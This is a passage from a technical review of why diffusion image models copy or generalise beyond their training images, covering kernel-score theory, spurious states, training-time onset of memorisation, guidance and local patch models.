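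Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained two networks, each on its own set of face images. With up to 100 images per set, each network produced a near-exact copy of an image from its own set, so the two outputs were different faces. With 1,000, the outputs resembled training images but had distorted regions. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly the same face, which did not resemble any image in either set. The researchers also tested bedroom photographs and a second architecture.

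The kernel formula predicts that two samplers following the empirical scores of disjoint sets must end on different images, however large the sets are. The formula describes these networks well for sets of 100 images but fails for sets of 100,000.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues also compared training and test error. At 100,000 images, their networks removed noise from new faces as well as from training faces. That rules out a general advantage on training images, but a network that had stored one training image in a thousand would still have almost the same average error on both groups. Two networks with equal average errors can also make different mistakes, which could lead to different faces over many denoising steps. When the two networks' outputs agree, the learned function must depend very little on which photographs were in the training set.

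Agreement does not make the function correct, because both networks could share the same error. Suppose we draw two very large samples from a distribution with two humps, like the five numbers earlier, and fit a single Gaussian to each. The two curves will be almost identical, and both will peak in the gap where there are no data. The experiment measures only variance, which is the part of the error that changes from sample to sample, and not bias, which is the part that remains. Kadkhodaie and colleagues define generalisation as near-zero variance and take the quality of the faces as a sign of low bias, though they note that good faces do not guarantee it. Their explanation is that the networks tend to use wave-like patterns that follow the contours of an image, and that this tendency happens to suit photographs.

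### Between copying and generalising

Kadkhodaie and colleagues' distorted faces at 1,000 images suggest an intermediate stage. Pham, Raya and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization to Generalization*, predict one from the theory of associative memories, which are networks that store patterns and recover them from damaged versions. Each stored pattern is a low point in a landscape called the energy, and recovery consists of moving downhill. For a diffusion model with the empirical score, the energy is

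E(x) = −2σ² log Σᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

This is the logarithm of the kernel density estimate, without its additive constant, multiplied by −2σ², so moving downhill means following the empirical score. The same formula describes a modern associative memory that stores the training images.

An overloaded memory develops "spurious states", low points in its energy that match no stored pattern. With training points at −1 and +1, the energy has two low points while the noise level σ is below 1. At σ = 1 they merge at 0, which is not a training point. But as the sampler lowers σ, the low point splits again, so the run still ends on a training point. Spurious states can appear in finished images only if the network is smoother than the formula. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that their argument assumes an ideal network and needed testing on real ones.

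Pham and colleagues trained networks on four image collections, with 38 training-set sizes for each, and generated four times as many images as each training set contained. They called an output memorised if it had a near-duplicate in the training set, spurious if it had one only among the other outputs, and generalised if it had none. As the training set grew, the share of memorised images fell and the share of generalised ones rose. The share of spurious images peaked in between, at about 4,900 training images for photographs of churches. They also added noise to finished images and checked whether the network could restore them. It could generally restore memorised images after the most noise, spurious ones after less, and generalised ones only after very little.

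One spurious image was a shirt with a single sleeve, from a collection whose shirts had two sleeves or none. Pham and colleagues do not claim that spurious states are mixtures of training images, or that they look bad. The images are novel, but a model that keeps generating the same new shirt lacks fidelity, because it does not match a distribution in which exact repeats almost never occur.

There is good evidence for this stage, but its size is uncertain. Pham (2026) gives a revised account in the doctoral thesis *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, explaining that the researchers set the thresholds by hand for each training-set size. They detected more spurious images when they generated eight times as many images as the training set held. Pham also describes the Stable Diffusion examples as handpicked, and does not claim to prove that spurious states cause generalisation.

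### Duplicates, labels and prompts

Most of the images that Nasr and colleagues extracted from Stable Diffusion occurred at least 100 times in the training set, although their search exaggerates the pattern because it began with duplicated images. In a perfectly trained model, duplicates should change only how often an image is copied. An image that occurs m times has m times the weight in the kernel formula, so the model would return it m times as often. Stable Diffusion probably differs because a real network fits sharp detail only where doing so reduces the training loss most, and an image with 100 duplicates counts 100 times in the loss.

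Duplicates matter less on a small dataset. When Nasr and colleagues removed 5,275 near-duplicates from CIFAR-10 and trained again, the number of copied images fell from 1,280 to 986, so most of the copying did not depend on duplicates.

Labels and prompts fit the kernel formula better. The best denoiser for a given label averages only the training images with that label, so each label has its own, smaller training set. Gu and colleagues found that class labels increased copying, and that random labels, which carry no information about the images, increased it just as much. With 5,000 training images, about 10% of outputs were copies when every image had the same label, and over 90% were copies when the images were split among 1,000 random labels, or about five per label. In the collapse formula for independent Gaussian data, the noise level at which one example dominates the average rises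 from 13τ to 31τ when the training set shrinks from 5,000 examples to five.

Gu and colleagues gave each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images its own label. The best denoiser then returns the labelled image whatever the noise, so EDM only has to learn which image goes with each label. Over 65% of its outputs were copies of training images, compared with none without labels. The labels add some weights to the network, but the result still makes it hard to argue that EDM generates new images simply because it lacks the capacity to store its training images.

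A text prompt works like a label that few images share. The prompt "Ann Graham Lotz" made Stable Diffusion reproduce one training photograph to within a distance of 0.031. "A Photograph of Barack Obama" gave a recognisable portrait, but its distance to every training image was above 0.3. The training set probably contains many different photographs of Obama, which would explain this result under the kernel formula. A prompt can also select a small group of training images. Di and colleagues generated 20 images per prompt, and the outputs of a single prompt matched up to 17 different training images, as one would expect if the starting noise determines which member of the group the sampler reaches.

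Gu and colleagues saw the same effect when they trained Stable Diffusion further on 400 pictures of ten kinds of object. With one generic prompt for all pictures, 22% of outputs were copies, compared with 47% when the prompts named the object. With 2,000 pictures, both figures were below 0.3%.

### Guidance

Most text-to-image systems also use guidance, which exaggerates the effect of the prompt. The network estimates the clean image once without the prompt, D(x), and once with it, D(x, c), and the sampler uses

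D(x) + g (D(x, c) − D(x))

With g = 1, this is the ordinary estimate for the prompt. Kim, Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, compared g = 1 with g = 7.5 in Stable Diffusion v1.4, using 436 prompts from Webster's work and 50 starting noises per prompt. They measured copying with a network built to detect it, and the scores were consistently higher with guidance (g = 7.5).

The two training points show why. Suppose +1 has the prompt c. At high noise, D(x) is close to 0 and D(x, c) is 1, so with g = 7.5 the guided estimate is about 7.5, which overshoots the training point but lies in its direction. Kim and colleagues found that in Stable Diffusion, too, the first estimate for a memorised prompt points towards the training image but is too large, and that runs from different noise soon converge on that image.

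They conclude that overfitting alone cannot explain memorisation, because with guidance the early estimates are further from the training image for memorised prompts than for others. But without guidance, the estimates for memorised prompts are closer to the training image at every reported step, as overfitting would predict. Since training does not use guidance, a more natural explanation is that overfitting stores the image and guidance strengthens the pull towards it. The kernel formula explains the direction of that pull but not its strength, because its estimates never leave the range of the training data.

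## Does training end before diffusion models memorise?

Training on a large dataset probably ends before the model memorises it. A network that can copy its training set first learns to make good new images, and starts copying only later. This delay increases with the size of the training set, and for a large set it is longer than anyone trains. It is less clear what the network has learnt when training stops, and individual training images can influence its output before any copying begins.

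### Two training times

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues, in *Why Diffusion Models Don’t Memorize*, shrank the CelebA faces to 32 by 32 grey pixels and trained networks with 4 million weights on sets of 128 to 32,768 faces. At intervals during training, they generated 10,000 images and counted copies with the one-third test. They measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of features that a separate network extracts from generated and real images. A lower FID is better.

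The FID reached its lowest level after about 100,000 training steps, however many photographs the network had. Copying began later, and the delay grew with the size of the training set. When the researchers divided training time by the number of photographs, the curves for copying coincided and rose at about 300 steps per photograph. With 1,024 photographs, that means about 300,000 steps. The images from this network were clearly new at 100,000 steps and close to training photographs at 1.62 million. With 32,768 photographs, copying would begin at almost 10 million steps. With fewer than about 330, it would begin before the images became good, so stopping early could not produce good images without copying.

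Larger training sets delay copying even when networks have seen each image equally often. With batches of 512 images, the delay could be explained by repetition, because networks trained on the larger sets had seen each photograph about 150,000 times when copying began, whatever the value of n. Bonnaire and colleagues therefore also used the whole training set at every step, so that after a given number of steps all networks had seen each of their images equally often. The number of steps before copying began still grew in proportion to n.

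The training time before a network produced good images and the time before it began copying training images were both inversely proportional to its width, so widening the network shortened both by the same factor.

*Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* reports the same proportionality in independent experiments, which trained much larger networks (about 500 million weights) on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images. After 262,144 steps, the share of generated images that were copies ranged from 1% for the largest training set to 100% for smaller ones. When training on the largest set stopped at the onset of memorisation, the network had an FID of 5.4 and produced no copies. The proportionality also held for a text model that hides characters instead of adding Gaussian noise, trained on 64 to 1,024 Wikipedia passages, so the delay before memorisation is not limited to images.

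Kadkhodaie and colleagues found that two networks generated nearly identical images from the same noise when each was trained on 100,000 faces. *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* shows that 2,048 faces each are enough if training is short. Its two networks, which had no training faces in common, generated nearly identical images early in training, but their images diverged when memorisation set in.

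Stopping training before memorisation begins may not be enough to get good images. The paper also describes networks trained on strings from an artificial grammar with nested rules, which lets researchers check which rules a network has learnt. With a moderate number of strings, the network began to memorise when it had learnt only the lowest-level rules, which govern neighbouring symbols. With more strings, it learnt the whole grammar before it began to memorise. On a small dataset, stopping early enough to avoid copies may therefore mean stopping before the large-scale structure is right.

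### Why single examples take longer

To explain the proportionality, Bonnaire and colleagues analyse a network simple enough to solve exactly, which they take from George, Veiga and Macris, in *Denoising Score Matching with Random Features*. It estimates the score as

s(x) = A φ(Wx/√d) / √p

Here W is a table of random numbers that stays fixed, φ is a nonlinear function applied to each entry, and p is the number of entries, or features. Training changes only A. The output is linear in A and the loss is quadratic, so training splits into separate directions that do not affect each other. Along each direction, the remaining error after training time τ shrinks as

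e^(−cλτ)

where c is the same for all directions and λ is an eigenvalue. It measures how strongly the features vary in that direction across the noised training images. The network learns directions with a large λ quickly and those with a small λ slowly.

Bonnaire and colleagues calculate the eigenvalues for the case where p is much larger than n, and n is much larger than the dimension d. About d of the eigenvalues are large and depend only on the distribution the images come from, so another training set would give the same ones. About n of them are smaller by a factor of roughly n/d and depend on the particular training sample. The rest have no effect on the loss. The network therefore first learns what all images share, and takes about n/d times as long to fit what is specific to its training examples.

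A rough argument makes the factor of n plausible. The loss is an average over n images, so a change that helps with only one image lowers the loss by 1/n as much as one that helps equally with all of them, and the gradient towards it is weaker by the same factor. This is true even if the network sees every image at every step, which fits the full-batch experiment. Suppose c = 1, a shared direction has λ = 1 and a direction specific to one image has λ = 0.001. At τ = 5, the network has learnt 99% of the first and 0.5% of the second. It needs τ = 5,000 to learn 99% of the second, and 10,000 if the training set doubles and λ halves.

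The calculation covers one noise level at a time and describes the loss, not the generated images. The constant of 300 steps per photograph depends on the optimiser. It comes from plain stochastic gradient descent with momentum, and both times were much shorter with Adam, the optimiser most people use. George and colleagues found that memorisation also depends on how many noisy versions of each image the network sees, not just on n and p.

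### Steps too large to settle

Wu, Marion and colleagues (2025) argue in *Taking a Big Step* that the learning rate can permanently keep a network away from the empirical score. If so, even a network with enough capacity to copy its training data might never do so, however long it trains.

A single weight θ with loss λθ²/2 has its minimum at zero, and a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies θ by 1 − ηλ. With η = 0.1 and λ = 15, the factor is −0.5, so θ crosses the minimum but ends up closer to it. With λ = 25, the factor is −1.5, and every step takes θ further away. Gradient descent can therefore settle only in minima whose curvature λ is below 2/η. At low noise the empirical score is very steep, and a network that reproduces it sits in a narrow minimum that large steps move away from.

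Wu and colleagues prove a version of this for one-dimensional data and two-layer networks. If the noise level σ is low and the learning rate is at least of order σ², stochastic gradient descent cannot settle stably at a minimum whose loss is arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. Their experiments suggest that the learning rate matters in higher dimensions too.

The theorem still allows copying, because it excludes only an arbitrarily good fit to the empirical score, and a network can produce recognisable copies with a decent fit. Gu and colleagues' networks copied small training sets without special precautions about the learning rate. Bonnaire and colleagues note that the change from copying to new images as datasets grow occurs in networks that already have this and other safeguards, so they look for its main cause elsewhere.

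### Do random targets fill the gaps?

Vastola (2025) argues in *Generalization through variance* that diffusion models generalise in large part because their training targets are random. For a noisy image x, the loss compares the network's output with the one clean image that was noised to make x, rather than with D*(x), the average of all the clean images that could have produced it. The best possible denoiser is the same for both targets, but a network trained for a limited time sees only a limited number of the random ones.

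With training points at −1 and +1, the variance of the target at x is 1 − tanh²(x/σ²). At σ = 0.3, this is 1 at the midpoint, where the target is equally likely to be either point, and about 0.00006 at x = 0.5, where it is almost certain to be +1. The network's errors should therefore be largest in the gaps between training points. Vastola shows that, averaged over training runs, these errors act like extra noise in the sampler, concentrated in those gaps. The resulting distribution typically looks like the training set with some of its gaps filled in.

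The derivation covers models that are linear in a set of fixed features, and infinitely wide networks. For the linear models, the effect persists only if the number of features grows in proportion to the number of noisy samples seen in training; otherwise the randomness averages out. In examples with three training points on a line and four in a plane, the models put probability between the points, in places that depend on the features. Vastola notes that in the simplest case the extra noise can make the gaps emptier, because the sampler spends less time where the noise is strong.

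Bertrand, Gagneux and colleagues (2025), in *On the Closed-Form of Flow Matching*, object that such low-dimensional examples are misleading. In flow matching, t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (a finished image), and t corresponds to a noise level of σ = (1 − t)/t. They compared the random target with the exact average on noised training examples. For 50,000 points in a plane, the two pointed in different directions until late in the process. For CIFAR-10, they almost coincided from before t = 0.2, or σ = 4, because a single training image already had nearly all the weight in the average. The targets for photographs are therefore random only at the very start of generation.

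Bertrand and colleagues also trained networks with less random targets. Instead of the one clean image, they used a weighted average of up to 1,000 training images, always including the clean one. On CIFAR-10 and CelebA, the FID on held-out images got no worse and even improved slightly. This is weaker evidence against Vastola's explanation than it seems, because FID alone could miss a rise in copying. They found that a network trained on 1,000 images had a low FID on held-out images while it was memorising.

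In a more telling experiment, they let the sampler follow the exact empirical formula up to some time t and the trained network from then on. When they switched at t = 0.2, the images were as new as the network's own. When they switched at t = 0.4, or σ = 1.5, the images were nearly the training photographs that the formula alone would have produced. The steps between those two times therefore determine whether the sampler reproduces a training photograph, and by then the targets are hardly random. For photographs, the evidence favours Bertrand and colleagues. The images are new because the network fails to fit the empirical formula at fairly high noise, and random targets do not seem to be the reason it fails.

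### Predictions and surprises on CIFAR-10

Marion and Wu tested the findings in this literature. Before training any networks, they sketched the curves they expected. They then trained networks with 3 to 201 million weights on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images, and also varied the batch size and learning rate. They counted memorisation as starting when the training and test losses diverge. Bonnaire and colleagues had found that this happens somewhat before a model first generates copies of its training images.

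The onset of memorisation was proportional to the number of training images, in line with the main prediction. Larger networks memorised sooner but made better images beforehand. Larger training sets delayed memorisation and improved the images. A single ratio of weights to images therefore cannot explain both the timing of memorisation and the quality of the images.

Higher learning rates and smaller batches also improved the best quality reached before memorisation. Wu and colleagues' theory suggests that large steps should help, but their theorem is about where training finally settles, and this benefit came much earlier.

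Marion and Wu's result for batch size is harder to reconcile with Bonnaire and colleagues' rejection of the repetition explanation. The number of steps before memorisation began was inversely proportional to the batch size, so it began after about the same number of passes through the data, as the repetition explanation predicts. The two findings may still be compatible, because Marion and Wu's batches held only 16 to 128 images, and batch size may stop affecting the number of steps once batches are large. An experiment that ran from small batches up to the full dataset would show whether it does.

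In Marion and Wu's runs, the distance between the distributions of generated and real images fell, rose, and then fell again, a pattern known as double descent. They had expected it to fall while the network generalised and rise once it memorised. In the middle of training, the network had a low training loss but generated images whose distribution was far from the real one.

Ordinary overfitting cannot explain this, because the distances to the training images and to the test images rose and fell together. Copying could explain the second fall, since copies of training images statistically resemble both sets. The rise before it has no agreed explanation. Marion and Wu suspected that the network learns different noise levels at different times, but they found no meaningful pattern when they split the loss by noise level. They point out the same bump in Bonnaire and colleagues' FID curve for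 1,024 faces, but did not see it in their own similar experiments on ImageNet.

*Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues, August 2026) describes a bad middle phase of this kind in theory. It studies very wide networks whose weights barely move during training, with about as many training examples as the number of dimensions, d. At training times of order d, the network learns the covariance of the data, and its test loss reaches a minimum. If training continues for a time that is a higher power of d, the training loss falls to almost nothing because the network adds a narrow bump to its output around every training example. Everywhere else, the network no longer uses the covariance and treats its input as pure noise. It reaches the empirical score and copies training examples only after a time longer than any power of d.

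Such a network can overfit badly for a long time without copying anything, since the sampler's path almost never comes close enough to a training example to meet a bump. In that phase it generates neither the true distribution nor the training set, much like Marion and Wu's networks in the middle of training. The resemblance is only suggestive, because the networks in the theory generate only Gaussian samples until at least the start of overfitting, so they could not produce a photograph. Copying also starts much later in the theory than in real image networks. Bonnaire and colleagues counted copies directly in real image networks and saw them begin at a time proportional to n, which in the theory is when the network only starts to fit single examples.

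Marion and Wu conclude that the question of why large diffusion models do not memorise is "largely resolved". They argue that memorisation takes time proportional to the size of the dataset, and that people stop training before then. At Bonnaire and colleagues' rate of 300 steps per image, Stable Diffusion would take 48 billion steps to memorise its 160 million training images. The rate would certainly be different for that network, but it could be much lower and training would still end first. The argument applies to typical images, and does little to explain the hundred or so copies reported in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*.

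They think the pressing question is now what a network learns before it memorises. They are right that knowing when memorisation starts does not answer this, because an untrained network does not copy training images either. One possible answer is that the network learns to recombine small patches of training images, since models that do this match real networks at this early stage.

### Drifting towards the training set

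Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026) found in *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models* that generalisation and memorisation overlap, whereas the timing account suggests that one follows the other. They repeated Bonnaire and colleagues' set-up, training 15 networks on 1,024 faces each, and compared the images that networks with different training faces generated from the same noise. The images became more alike at first, then started to become less alike well before the test loss reached its minimum. By that minimum, two networks could turn the same noise into markedly different faces, some with features of the nearest training photograph. The one-third test flagged fewer than one image in 1,000.

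A network can get better at denoising new images while relying more on its training images. Garnier-Brun and colleagues studied how this happens using artificial sequences of 16 symbols, built from nested rules, for which they could compute the ideal denoiser exactly. The network learnt short-range rules first and long-range ones later. With 12,000 training sequences, it learnt all but the highest level of rules in much the same way whichever sequences it was given. There were too few sequences to determine the highest level, so the network approximated it from its own examples. This approximation was biased but still better than none, so the test loss kept falling. The biased phase was longer with 5,000 sequences, and the bias was negligible with 70,000.

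This also happens without neural networks. Garnier-Brun and colleagues smoothed the training sequences by different amounts, without training a model, and the amount with the lowest test loss generated sequences that were too close to the training data. Biroli and Mézard found something similar for kernel density estimates, where the bandwidth with the smallest error makes the estimate depend on a few nearby data points. So stopping at the minimum of the test loss is not a reliable way to protect the people in the training photographs. It is unknown how much this matters for large systems, because the experiments used small sets of small images and the bias shrank as the data increased.

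Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Diffusion Models Generalize but Not in the Way You Might Think*, found that networks can overfit and yet seem to generate normally. They tested EDM and its successor EDM2 on CIFAR and on 64×64-pixel ImageNet images. At each noise level, they compared the error on noised training images with that on noised validation images. The gap was largest at intermediate noise and grew with longer training and larger networks. Eventually the validation error went up. But when they generated images in the usual way and compared them with both the training and validation sets, the gap between the two comparisons levelled off or even shrank.

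To find out why, they ran the sampler only as far as an intermediate noise level, between about 2.2 and 0.6, and removed the remaining noise in one step. The gap stayed small. They conclude that the network overfits on noised versions of its training examples, but that the sampler passes through other points at the same noise levels. They do not explain why that should preserve generalisation. Bertrand and colleagues' switching experiment suggests that it does so because, by σ = 1.5, the sampler's path already leads to a new image and is no longer near any training example.

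The contrast may come partly from how they measured it. In the denoising test, they compared restored training images with the training set and restored validation images with the validation set, so a network that had memorised its training images had an advantage. They compared a single collection of generated images with both sets, and Marion and Wu found that this comparison hardly changes even when a network is copying. Counting near-copies among the final images from the same sampling runs would be a more direct test.

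## Can matching local patches predict the images a model generates?

Matching local patches can predict the images generated by small convolutional networks, and by larger networks early in training. The theory still uses a kernel-weighted average of training examples, but computes it separately for each pixel, using only a patch around that pixel. Distant parts of an image can then match different training images, which makes the whole image new. The predictions get worse when training continues or when the network can coordinate distant parts of the image.

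### One average per pixel

Convolutional networks apply the same small filters at every position in an image. This makes them local, meaning that the output at a pixel depends only on the input near it, and translation equivariant, meaning that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. The empirical denoiser has neither property, so in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) looked for the denoiser with the lowest training loss among those that have both.

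The loss is a sum of squared errors over pixels, so we can minimise it for one pixel at a time. Write x[p] for the value of the noisy image at pixel p, and x[Ωₚ] for the patch centred there. If the denoiser must be local, the best one is

D(x)[p] = Σᵢ wᵢ(p) xᵢ[p], with wᵢ(p) ∝ exp(−‖x[Ωₚ] − xᵢ[Ωₚ]‖² / 2σ²)

where the weights for each pixel add up to 1. This local score model compares the noisy patch with the patch at the same position in every training image, and averages the pixels at the centres of those patches. If the patch is the whole image, the formula is the empirical denoiser again.

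If the denoiser must also be equivariant, it cannot use the position of a patch, so the comparison includes patches from every position q:

D(x)[p] = Σᵢ Σ_q wᵢ,_q(p) xᵢ[q], with wᵢ,_q(p) ∝ exp(−‖x[Ωₚ] − xᵢ[Ω_q]‖² / 2σ²)

For 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels, this equivariant local score model averages over 51.2 million patches. Equivariance adds little without locality, because a model that is only equivariant compares whole images in every shifted position and can only generate shifted copies of training images.

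Most convolutional networks pad the image with zeros, which lets them detect how close a pixel is to the edge. Kamb and Ganguli therefore derive a third version, which compares edge patches only with edge patches at the same distance from the border, and corner patches only with patches from the same corner.

### Mosaics of training patches

Kamb and Ganguli's simplest example has a training set of two images, one all black (every pixel −1) and one all white (every pixel +1). The empirical denoiser gives every pixel the same estimate, tanh(S/σ²), where S is the sum of all the pixel values in the noisy image. The whole image therefore turns black or white.

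With patches of 3 by 3 pixels, the formula is the same, but S sums only the nine values in the patch around each pixel. At σ = 2, a sum of 2 gives an estimate of 0.46, and a sum of −2 gives −0.46. One corner of the image can therefore turn white while another turns black.

Kamb and Ganguli prove that if the sampler settles as the noise goes to zero, every pixel ends with exactly the value at the centre of the training patch that best matches its surroundings. In the two-image example, each pixel must therefore have the majority colour of its own 3 by 3 patch. Vertical stripes satisfy this rule if they are at least two pixels wide. On an image 32 pixels wide whose opposite edges join, such stripes alone give about 4.9 million permitted images. A white square with sharp corners breaks the rule because only four of the nine pixels in the patch centred on each corner pixel are white.

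A training image also satisfies the rule, because each of its patches matches itself. The local model can therefore produce a copy, but copies are a tiny fraction of the images the rule permits.

Tests for copying that compare whole images would count nearly all these mosaics as new, although every pixel value comes from a training image. A mosaic need not contain large copied pieces, because neighbouring pixels can follow different training images and the patch around each pixel only has to resemble its match. If many neighbouring pixels follow the same image, the result is a partial copy, like those that Webster and Di and colleagues found in larger systems.

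### Comparing images from the same noise

Kamb and Ganguli tested the theory by giving a trained network and the formula the same starting noise and comparing the finished images pixel by pixel. They used a deterministic sampler, so the starting noise determined each image. They measured agreement with r², the share of the variation in one image's pixel values that the other accounts for, and took the median over 100 noise samples.

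The formula needs a patch size for each step. Kamb and Ganguli ran the networks on separate noise samples and chose the sizes that made the formula's output most similar to the network's. The best size started large and fell to 3 by 3 at the end. Apart from these patch sizes and the choice between versions of the model, everything in the prediction comes from the training images.

They tested a ResNet, a plain stack of convolutional layers with shortcuts between them, and a U-Net, which shrinks the image in stages and enlarges it again. The datasets were handwritten digits (MNIST), small pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST), CIFAR-10 photographs and CelebA faces. Kamb and Ganguli report these median r² values:

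| Network | Dataset | Best local model | Empirical denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | MNIST | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| ResNet | FashionMNIST | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| ResNet | CelebA | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| U-Net | MNIST | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| U-Net | FashionMNIST | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| U-Net | CIFAR-10 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| U-Net | CelebA | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| U-Net with attention | CIFAR-10 | 0.77 | 0.48 |

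The high r² values for clothing are less impressive given that the empirical denoiser, which only copies training images, reaches 0.80 for the U-Net. Pictures of clothing on a plain background probably resemble each other enough that even the wrong garment can score well. The CIFAR-10 results are much stronger evidence, because the local model more than doubles the empirical denoiser's r² for both convolutional networks.

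The CelebA faces show that a network can also learn to use position. The ResNet's output at a pixel can depend on at most a 17 by 17 region, while the U-Net's can depend on the whole image. The U-Net's faces are better structured than the ResNet's, and they match the local model that compares patches at the same position (0.90) better than the equivariant one (0.85). Eyes and mouths appear in nearly the same place in every CelebA picture, so a network that can detect a pixel's position has an advantage.

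### Trousers with three legs

Image generators are known for drawing the wrong number of fingers or limbs. Kamb and Ganguli's networks similarly generated trousers with three legs and tops with three sleeves. Given the same noise, the formula often produced the same defects.

Excessive locality explains the extra trouser legs. In roughly the last third of generation, the best patch was less than about five pixels wide. Two regions further apart than that can each develop into a leg, because the estimate for each region does not depend on how many legs the picture already has. Patches at the start are larger and fix the rough layout, but they cannot correct a third leg that takes shape later.

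These shared errors are good evidence for the theory. A network and a formula could both produce ordinary trousers because they are common in the training set, but their being common would not explain why both produce the same deformed pair.

### How much information identifies a training image?

Kamb and Ganguli had to measure the patch sizes in trained networks because their theory does not predict them. Hunt and colleagues derive a limit on patch size from the number of training images. They study a wider class, Bayesian information-restricted diffusion (BIRD) models, which estimate each pixel from a restricted observation C of the noisy image. C can be a patch or any other summary, even a random one. The estimate is still an average over training images, weighted by each image's probability given C.

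Before any observation, all n training images are equally likely, and the uncertainty about which one is underneath the noise is ln n. (With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.) The mutual information I(x₀; C) is the average amount by which the observation reduces uncertainty about a clean image x₀ from the true distribution. The remaining uncertainty about the training image is therefore

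ln n − I(x₀; C), if I(x₀; C) is less than ln n

0, if I(x₀; C) is ln n or more

In the first case, about n·e^(−I) training images remain plausible, and the estimate blends them. A different training set of the same size would give nearly the same blend, so the model generalises. In the second case, one training image has all the weight, and the model memorises. Fano's inequality, an older result, shows only that an observation must carry at least ln n nats to always identify the right image. Hunt and colleagues prove that the change from generalising to memorising happens exactly at ln n when the dataset and the observation are both large, under a mild condition on the tails of the probabilities.

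Identifying one image among 50,000 takes ln 50,000 = 10.8 nats. If the pixel values are independent Gaussians with standard deviation 1, each observed number carries ½ ln(1 + 1/σ²) nats, or 0.35 at σ = 1. A 3 by 3 colour patch contains 27 numbers and so carries 9.4 nats, which leaves about four training images plausible. A 5 by 5 patch carries 26 nats, enough to identify a single image. A complete 32 by 32 image carries 1,065 nats, and e^1065 is about 10^462, the number of training images that the collapse formula gave.

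Such patches are much smaller than the observations the proof assumes, so the change would be gradual. The example also overstates the information in a real patch, because neighbouring pixels contain much of the same information. Hunt and colleagues prove that the largest safe patch is at least as large as in the independent case.

### Why the patch must shrink

A patch carries more information when it is larger or less noisy, so the critical patch size, at which the information equals ln n, shrinks as the sampler removes noise. For the independent pixels above, the critical width is about 27 pixels at σ = 10, 8 at σ = 3 and 3 at σ = 1.

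At high noise, each number carries about 1/(2σ²) nats, and a patch of width L contains a multiple of L² numbers. Setting the total equal to ln n gives

L_c ∝ σ √(ln n)

Extra data widen the patch very slowly. Making it 41% wider means squaring the number of images, from 50,000 to 2.5 billion.

The best patch is usually close to the critical size, and Hunt and colleagues say that generation proceeds "at the edge of memorization". They added noise at σ = 1 to one training image and one test image, then removed it with patches of different widths. A width of 5 gave poor results on both images, and a width of 7 worked best on the test image. A width of 15 restored the training image perfectly but the test image badly.

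A patch that avoids memorisation may still be too small to denoise well. Noise hides fine detail first, so at higher noise a denoiser must combine pixels over a wider area. Hunt and colleagues call the width of this area the spectral scale. For scale-invariant images, whose statistics stay the same when you zoom in or out, the spectral scale grows in proportion to σ, as the critical patch does. If a dataset is large enough for the critical patch to cover the spectral scale at one noise level, it is therefore large enough at all of them, and larger images need no extra data.

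Natural images are nearly scale-invariant. The strength of their patterns falls with spatial frequency k as 1/k^(2−ε), with ε typically between 0.1 and 0.3. The number of training images must then satisfy

ln n ∝ (image width)^ε

Suppose ε = 0.2 and 50,000 images are just enough. Doubling the width raises ln n by 15%, so about 250,000 images are enough for pictures with four times as many pixels. If ln n had to grow in proportion to the number of pixels, 6 × 10^18 images would be needed.

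This explains much of how models can learn from realistic amounts of data, which the minimax rates left open. But the calculation applies only to linear denoisers, which estimate each pixel as a weighted sum of the noisy pixels. It doesn't estimate how many images a model needs to learn that trousers have two legs. It also assumes that image statistics are the same everywhere in the image, which is false for centred faces.

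### Larger networks early in training

Hunt and colleagues tested the local models on larger networks with attention, which lets the output at one position depend on any part of the image. Some were U-Nets with attention layers, and others were diffusion transformers, which divide the image into tiles and combine information from all of them in every layer. Each training set contained 10,000 images.

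Hunt and colleagues chose the patch sizes by how well the formula denoised held-out images instead of taking them from the networks, which makes their test stricter than Kamb and Ganguli's. They still chose between the local and equivariant versions of the formula according to the dataset.

Agreement between the predicted and generated images was highest after 10 to 30 epochs (passes through the training set), at an r² of about 0.9, and then slowly declined. For the transformers, the median r² fell from 0.91 at 30 epochs to 0.88 at 400 on CIFAR-10, and from 0.90 to 0.81 on MNIST. For the U-Nets, it fell from 0.90 to 0.87 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.85 to 0.80 on MNIST. Thirty epochs is only about 4,700 training steps for the transformers.

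Near the peak, the researchers compared six images made from the same noise. A U-Net, a transformer and the local formula each produced one image for each of two training sets that shared no images, and all six results were very similar. Kadkhodaie and colleagues had found that networks trained on different faces can generate the same face. Here, a formula with no trained weights also generates nearly the same image. At this stage, the generated image therefore depends little on the choice of network or the particular sample of training images.

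The later decline in r² could mean that the networks are learning structure that extends beyond the patches, or that they are starting to memorise their 10,000 training images. Comparing networks trained on separate sets of images at this later stage could show which is happening, because memorisation would make the images they generate diverge from each other.

The size of the decline is also uncertain. Hunt and colleagues note that r² understates how much the images visibly change. A pixel-by-pixel measure gives a lot of weight to large areas of similar brightness, and turning a vague shape into a recognisable animal may alter few of those areas.

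### Does locality come from the network or the images?

Kamb and Ganguli attribute locality to convolution. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, argue that it comes from correlations between pixels. Their main evidence is that the best linear denoiser, the Wiener filter, is also local, although it has no convolutional layers and can use every pixel.

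Suppose two pixels each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. At a noise level of σ = 1, the best linear estimate of the first pixel gives a weight of 0.37 to its own noisy value and 0.28 to its neighbour's. At σ = 0.1, the weights are 0.95 and 0.04. The neighbour helps when the pixel's own value is unreliable, but adds little when that value is accurate. If the pixels were uncorrelated, the neighbour would get no weight at any noise level. Correlations in photographs generally weaken with distance, so the region useful for estimating a pixel is local and shrinks as the noise falls.

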